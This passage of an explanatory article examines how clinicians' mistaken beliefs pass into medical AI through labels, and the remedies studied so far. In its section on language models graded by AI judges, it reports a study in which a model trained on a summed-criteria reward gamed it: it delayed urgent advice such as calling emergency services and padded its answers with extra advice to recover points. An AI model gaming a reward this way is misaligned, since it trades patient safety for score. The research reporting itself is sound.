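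GPT-6 Astra was much worse at identifying which unexpected patterns were real. It listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that were not established medical knowledge, and only 11 percent of them held in later patients, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A hospital that treated every unexpected association in its model as an inherited belief would therefore mostly be investigating statistical noise.

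A more serious weakness of using the search for this purpose is that GPT-6 Astra judged whether a risk factor's direction was wrong by comparing it with medical knowledge. If clinicians mistakenly believe that a sign has diagnostic value, and the model was trained on the same textbooks they learned from, the sign will look correct.

Some methods look for biased labels without any independent results. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests one on medical images in which someone has outlined a structure or a lesion. When the bias was moderate, the method could detect which group of patients had worse labels, but the paper describes the measurements as indicators of possible bias, not estimates of the true error. If every clinician diagnosed zinc deficiency in every patient with flecks, the diagnoses would be perfectly consistent and such a method would have nothing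 to detect.

### Getting better labels

The most direct remedy is to train on outcomes that clinicians' mistaken beliefs could not have affected. Such outcomes are already recorded for some tasks. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an American surgical risk calculator based on 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, whose developers could compare its predictions with recorded deaths and complications. Most diagnoses have no comparable record, so a hospital would have to test people whom doctors would not otherwise have tested. That is easy to justify for a cheap blood test but not for catheterization, which carries a risk of stroke.

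Randomization can require fewer resources when a model is already in use. Corbin and colleagues propose withholding some of the model's alerts at random, which works because the hospital knows the exact probability of withholding. If an alert advises against a test and the hospital withholds 5 percent of such alerts, each patient tested as a result represents 20 similar patients. The hospital could instead study patients whose doctors ignored the alert, but Corbin and colleagues note that doctors may do so for reasons missing from the record. Their method is imprecise because a few heavily weighted patients can change the estimate considerably.

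Natural variation in testing, such as the differences between triage shifts in the heart attack study, provides some of the same information without an experiment. Suppose on some shifts doctors test 40 of 1,000 patients who have a certain sign and find 8 cases. On other shifts, they test 80 of 1,000 similar patients and find 10. The 40 extra tests found only 2 cases, or 5 percent. If extra tests of patients without the sign found disease 15 percent of the time, doctors are probably giving the sign too much weight. This comparison assumes that patients on the two kinds of shift are alike. It also leaves out patients whom doctors would not test on any shift, and these may include patients with a valid sign that everyone neglects.

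Where developers must use clinicians' judgments, they can at least record where each label came from. The STANDING Together recommendations, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, call for documenting who decided on the labels and how they produced them, and for warning about labels that depend on someone's discretion or stand in for something else. If the records also identify the clinician, a hospital can see whether only a few physicians associate flecks with zinc deficiency or all of them do. Comparing physicians can correct the error if only a few make it, but if they all do, the hospital needs blood tests.

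Labels made by software need the same documentation. *False Confidence* (2026) describes a model that outlines neck bones in medical images. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, its outlines scored about 0.89 against experts' outlines and 0.97 against those of another model that had partly learned from the same experts. In a fairness audit of the same predictions, none of 63 comparisons was statistically significant when the experts' outlines were the reference, but 11 were when the other model's outlines were used.

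### When removing a variable helps

A developer who cannot get better labels may try removing the questionable input. Deleting doctors' orders may not be enough to remove care-process signals. Yang and colleagues point out that staff who suspect a condition also take more physiological measurements, and that doctors' decisions may also help define the outcome.

One recommendation is to test a model on predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspicion, and to repeat the test for each version. An updated version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 overall. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first relevant order or, if there was none, when the patient met the sepsis criteria. The earlier version's AUROC fell to 0.47 on predictions made before clinicians acted. The two evaluations used somewhat different cutoffs, but the newer result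 is much more encouraging.

Removing an input usually makes a model worse at predicting its label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when it nevertheless makes the model better at predicting the truth. Let $Y$ be the patient's true condition, $Y'$ the recorded label, $Z$ the doubtful variable and $X$ the other inputs. One model predicts the label from $X$ and $Z$, written $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$, and the other predicts it from $X$ alone. Their result for the difference in average squared error against the true condition is equivalent to

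$$\text{error with } Z - \text{error without } Z = E\bigl[\text{Var}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z} \mid X)\bigr] - 2\,E\bigl[\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},\, Y \mid X)\bigr]$$

The first term measures how much $Z$ changes the predictions for patients who are otherwise alike, and it is positive whenever the model uses $Z$. The second term measures whether those changes go in the same direction as the true condition. If they are unrelated to it or go in the opposite direction, removing $Z$ must reduce the error. So when $Z$ enters the model as a simple weighted term, a developer should drop it if its association with the true condition, given the other inputs, is zero or has the opposite sign from its association with the label.

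The equation also applies when $Z$ is a valid sign that is overweighted in the label. If the model gives $Z$ a positive weight of $w$, and the best weight for predicting the true condition is $b$, the error with $Z$ minus the error without it is proportional to $w^2 - 2wb$. Removing $Z$ therefore reduces error whenever $b$ is less than half of $w$.

The original fingernail example shows both the benefit and the limit of removing an input. If half of the patients have flecks, the model overestimates their risk by 20 points and is right about the rest, so its average squared error is 200. If the flecks are removed from its inputs, it predicts 20 percent for everyone. The true rate is 10 percent, so the average squared error falls to 100. The model no longer predicts a higher risk for people with flecks, but it still predicts twice as much disease as there is because the false diagnoses remain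 in the labels.

A model's ability to rank patients also matters, not just its squared error. Suppose a valid sign raises the true risk by 10 percentage points and the model adds 30. Removing the sign would reduce the squared error. But if the sign were the model's only input, the model could not rank patients without it, whereas the exaggerated version ranks them correctly. A hospital choosing whom to test first might reasonably keep the sign.

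A variable can have opposite associations with the label and the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this with arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offenses but is more likely to be arrested again. Similarly, if two patients have the same number of past diagnoses, the one whose doctor orders many more tests is probably healthier but will probably receive more new diagnoses.

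The paper's health example uses a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues' cost study. One model predicts future medical costs from 150 variables, and another uses only 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. High-need patients were defined as those with at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the care program had, the smaller model found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients.

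Knowing which variables to drop is difficult. Developers can use records to measure how a variable relates to the label, but not how it relates to the true outcome. The choice therefore depends on assumptions unless someone collects the true outcome for at least some patients, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend. They also prove that extra inputs generally improve predictions if the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, so removing variables indiscriminately would be a mistake.

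### Letting experts choose the inputs

Clinicians could use their knowledge to remove misleading inputs before training. Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, using intensive care records from 7,777 hospital admissions of patients treated for asthma. They found 753 patterns of change in laboratory results around a prescription or procedure. Some of the researchers reviewed these patterns and judged 82 of them, involving 11 laboratory tests, relevant to asthma.

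Models that used only the 11 tests predicted death in hospital about as well as models that used 42. The AUROC for logistic regression was 0.64 with either set. For gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, it was 0.68 with 11 tests and 0.69 with 42. A shorter list is easier to inspect, but the result does not show that the experts removed spurious associations, because the 11 tests may contain most of the same information as the full set.

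The reviewers often disagreed with the statistics. They considered three of the ten prescription patterns most strongly associated with death relevant, and none of the top ten procedure patterns. They may have been right to reject the rest as products of how intensive care works. But they may also have rejected valid signs they did not recognize, just as the clinicians in the Chapmans' study overlooked a valid sign, seeing a monster in the fourth inkblot.

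When a model is trained to predict patient outcomes, training will tend to give little weight to a worthless sign that an expert keeps. But if an expert removes a valid sign, the model cannot learn it, however many patients are in the data. It is therefore safer to use experts' suggestions to add inputs to an outcome-trained model than to delete inputs they find implausible. If the labels are instead clinicians' judgments, training corrects neither mistake.

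### Training language models on grades

Developers who train language models on physicians' grading criteria often have another model, which Abou Mrad and colleagues call an AI judge, apply those criteria.

A judge can add its own errors to any false beliefs in the criteria. In one study, training with a reward that added up points for separate criteria led a model to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Measured against physicians' criteria held out of training, its answers became less appropriate than before training. In another study, judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them rated its answers less factually correct.

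Judges are also poor at detecting omissions. Across eight designs, they did little better than chance at distinguishing a complete clinical note from the same note with one fact removed. This could matter for valid signs that clinicians neglect. If the criteria don't mention such a sign, they give the judge no basis for penalizing a model that ignores it, and even a criterion that asks for completeness may not help.

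Adding judges may not help. In an evaluation of software for pediatric care, the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

Evidence is lacking on whether physicians' labels would be a better choice. In their November 2026 review, Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective comparison of clinical models that isolated the effect of judge-generated labels from that of clinician-generated ones and used clinical measures independent of the judge. The nearest study compared physician-revised criteria with automatically drafted ones and tested the results only on benchmarks.

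They propose a matched trial in which developers would train two copies of the same model on the same cases, with the same number of labels, methods and computing power. One copy would learn from a judge's labels, and the other from labels that clinicians wrote or independent reviewers settled. The judge's labels would pass if the first copy's performance fell short of the second's by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

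This would be a sensible test of whether a judge can replace clinicians, but it would not show whether the clinicians were right. Suppose clinicians' labels exaggerate the importance of flecks by 20 percentage points and the judge's labels exaggerate it by 19. Models trained on the two sets of labels would perform almost identically, so the judge would pass. If clinicians also graded the results, a third model that had correctly learned to ignore flecks might look worse than both.

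Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend independent measures, including patient outcomes when the claim is about outcomes. Blood tests would reveal the error in both models, but the trial could attribute the error to the labels only if it included another copy of the model trained on independently established results. The proposed comparison does not include one, and for many open-ended tasks, such as deciding whether a note is complete enough, no test result could supply the labels.

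### Whether clinicians notice

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some descriptions came with predictions from an ordinary model and some with those from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw images that explained the predictions by highlighting what the model had used.

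| | Change from the clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations, which were supposed to make the biased model's errors obvious, did not significantly reduce the harm it caused. One model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its explanation highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy fell mainly because clinicians became worse at ruling out diseases that patients did not have. This is the same kind of error as a false diagnosis based on a sign with no diagnostic value.

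The study was an online survey. Clinicians might be more careful with patients in front of them, and they might learn over time that a model is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a chance to learn this. The physicians treated 60 fictional patients for an invented disease and saw after each decision whether the patient recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and half as less sensitive, but the treatment worked equally well in both groups.

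In the first experiment, 105 physicians rated a treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, because 70 percent of treated patients recovered and 20 percent of untreated patients did. In the second, 118 other physicians used the same scale to rate a useless treatment. The correct rating was 0, because 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
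|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The first experiment shows how following a false classification can produce evidence for it. Because physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often, about 65 percent of them would have recovered, compared with 48 percent of the others. Someone who remembered only each group's recovery rate would conclude that the AI was right. The second experiment removed this misleading difference, because about 70 percent of both groups recovered whether or not they were treated. The physicians still believed in both the classification and the ineffective treatment.

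The participants' behavior is defensible, since they knew nothing else about the disease and physicians have good reason to follow validated systems. But the researchers did not tell them whether this system had been validated. The participants were paid online volunteers who reported their own profession. No group received labels from a human colleague, so the experiments don't show that physicians trust AI more than other sources. In the first experiment, participants' attitudes toward AI made no detectable difference.

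Neither study tested a belief that a model had learned from clinicians, which would probably be harder to detect. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had at least some chance of finding the highlighted bones absurd, but an explanation that highlighted flecks would reassure a physician who already diagnoses zinc deficiency from them.

### Agreement that looks like confirmation

A model that has inherited a physician's belief can make the physician more confident in it. Suppose the fingernail model flags every patient with flecks. In its evaluation against recorded diagnoses, it flagged 75 percent of patients with a diagnosis of zinc deficiency and 44 percent of the others. A physician sees a patient's flecks, estimates a 30 percent risk, and then sees the flag. If the physician treats the flag as new evidence and applies Bayes' rule with the published figures, the estimate rises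 to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.75}{0.30 \times 0.75 + 0.70 \times 0.44} \approx 0.42$$

The patient's true risk is still 10 percent. The flag adds no information beyond the flecks, which the physician has already taken into account. A colleague with the same belief would also agree, and the chart would then appear to contain three independent opinions.

Written opinions can also influence the next model that reads the chart. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models the same clinical evidence with different prior estimates of a patient's risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' predictions were off by an average of 0.33 when an extreme prior pointed toward the actual outcome and 0.59 when it pointed away. A mistaken opinion in a note could therefore mislead a model that had never learned the belief behind it.

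### When AI-influenced notes become training data

The physician's new diagnosis goes into the record, and developers may use it to train the next model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite one company whose AI software already drafts clinical notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Whether this feedback strengthens a false belief depends on how physicians combine the model's output with their own judgment.

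Suppose physicians and the current model both exaggerate the importance of flecks by 20 percentage points. If physicians average the model's estimate with their own, the exaggeration in the records stays at 20 points. If physicians then learn that flecks are worthless but keep giving the model half the weight, the exaggeration in the records will fall to 10 points in the next round of training, then 5, then 2.5. In this case the model keeps the belief in the records after physicians have abandoned it, although it doesn't strengthen the belief.

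The result is worse if physicians treat the model as independent confirmation. If they keep their own 20-point exaggeration and add half of the model's, the exaggeration in the records will grow to 30 points after one round, 35 after two, and eventually almost 40. These figures are hypothetical, and the size of the effect in real hospitals is unknown. It would depend on how often developers retrain their models and how much other data they use.

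A hospital can make the loop easier to detect by asking clinicians for their diagnosis before they see the model's, and by storing both. Vinas and colleagues mention this order as an alternative to the usual one. Record systems can also mark text drafted by software, so that developers can exclude it or give it less weight. Neither measure would correct a belief that clinicians already held.

Hospitals could also hide the model's output for a random sample of patients and train the next model only on those patients' records. The model couldn't directly influence those diagnoses, but the same clinicians would still be using it for their other patients. After a few years of agreeing with its output about flecks, they might make the same diagnosis without it.
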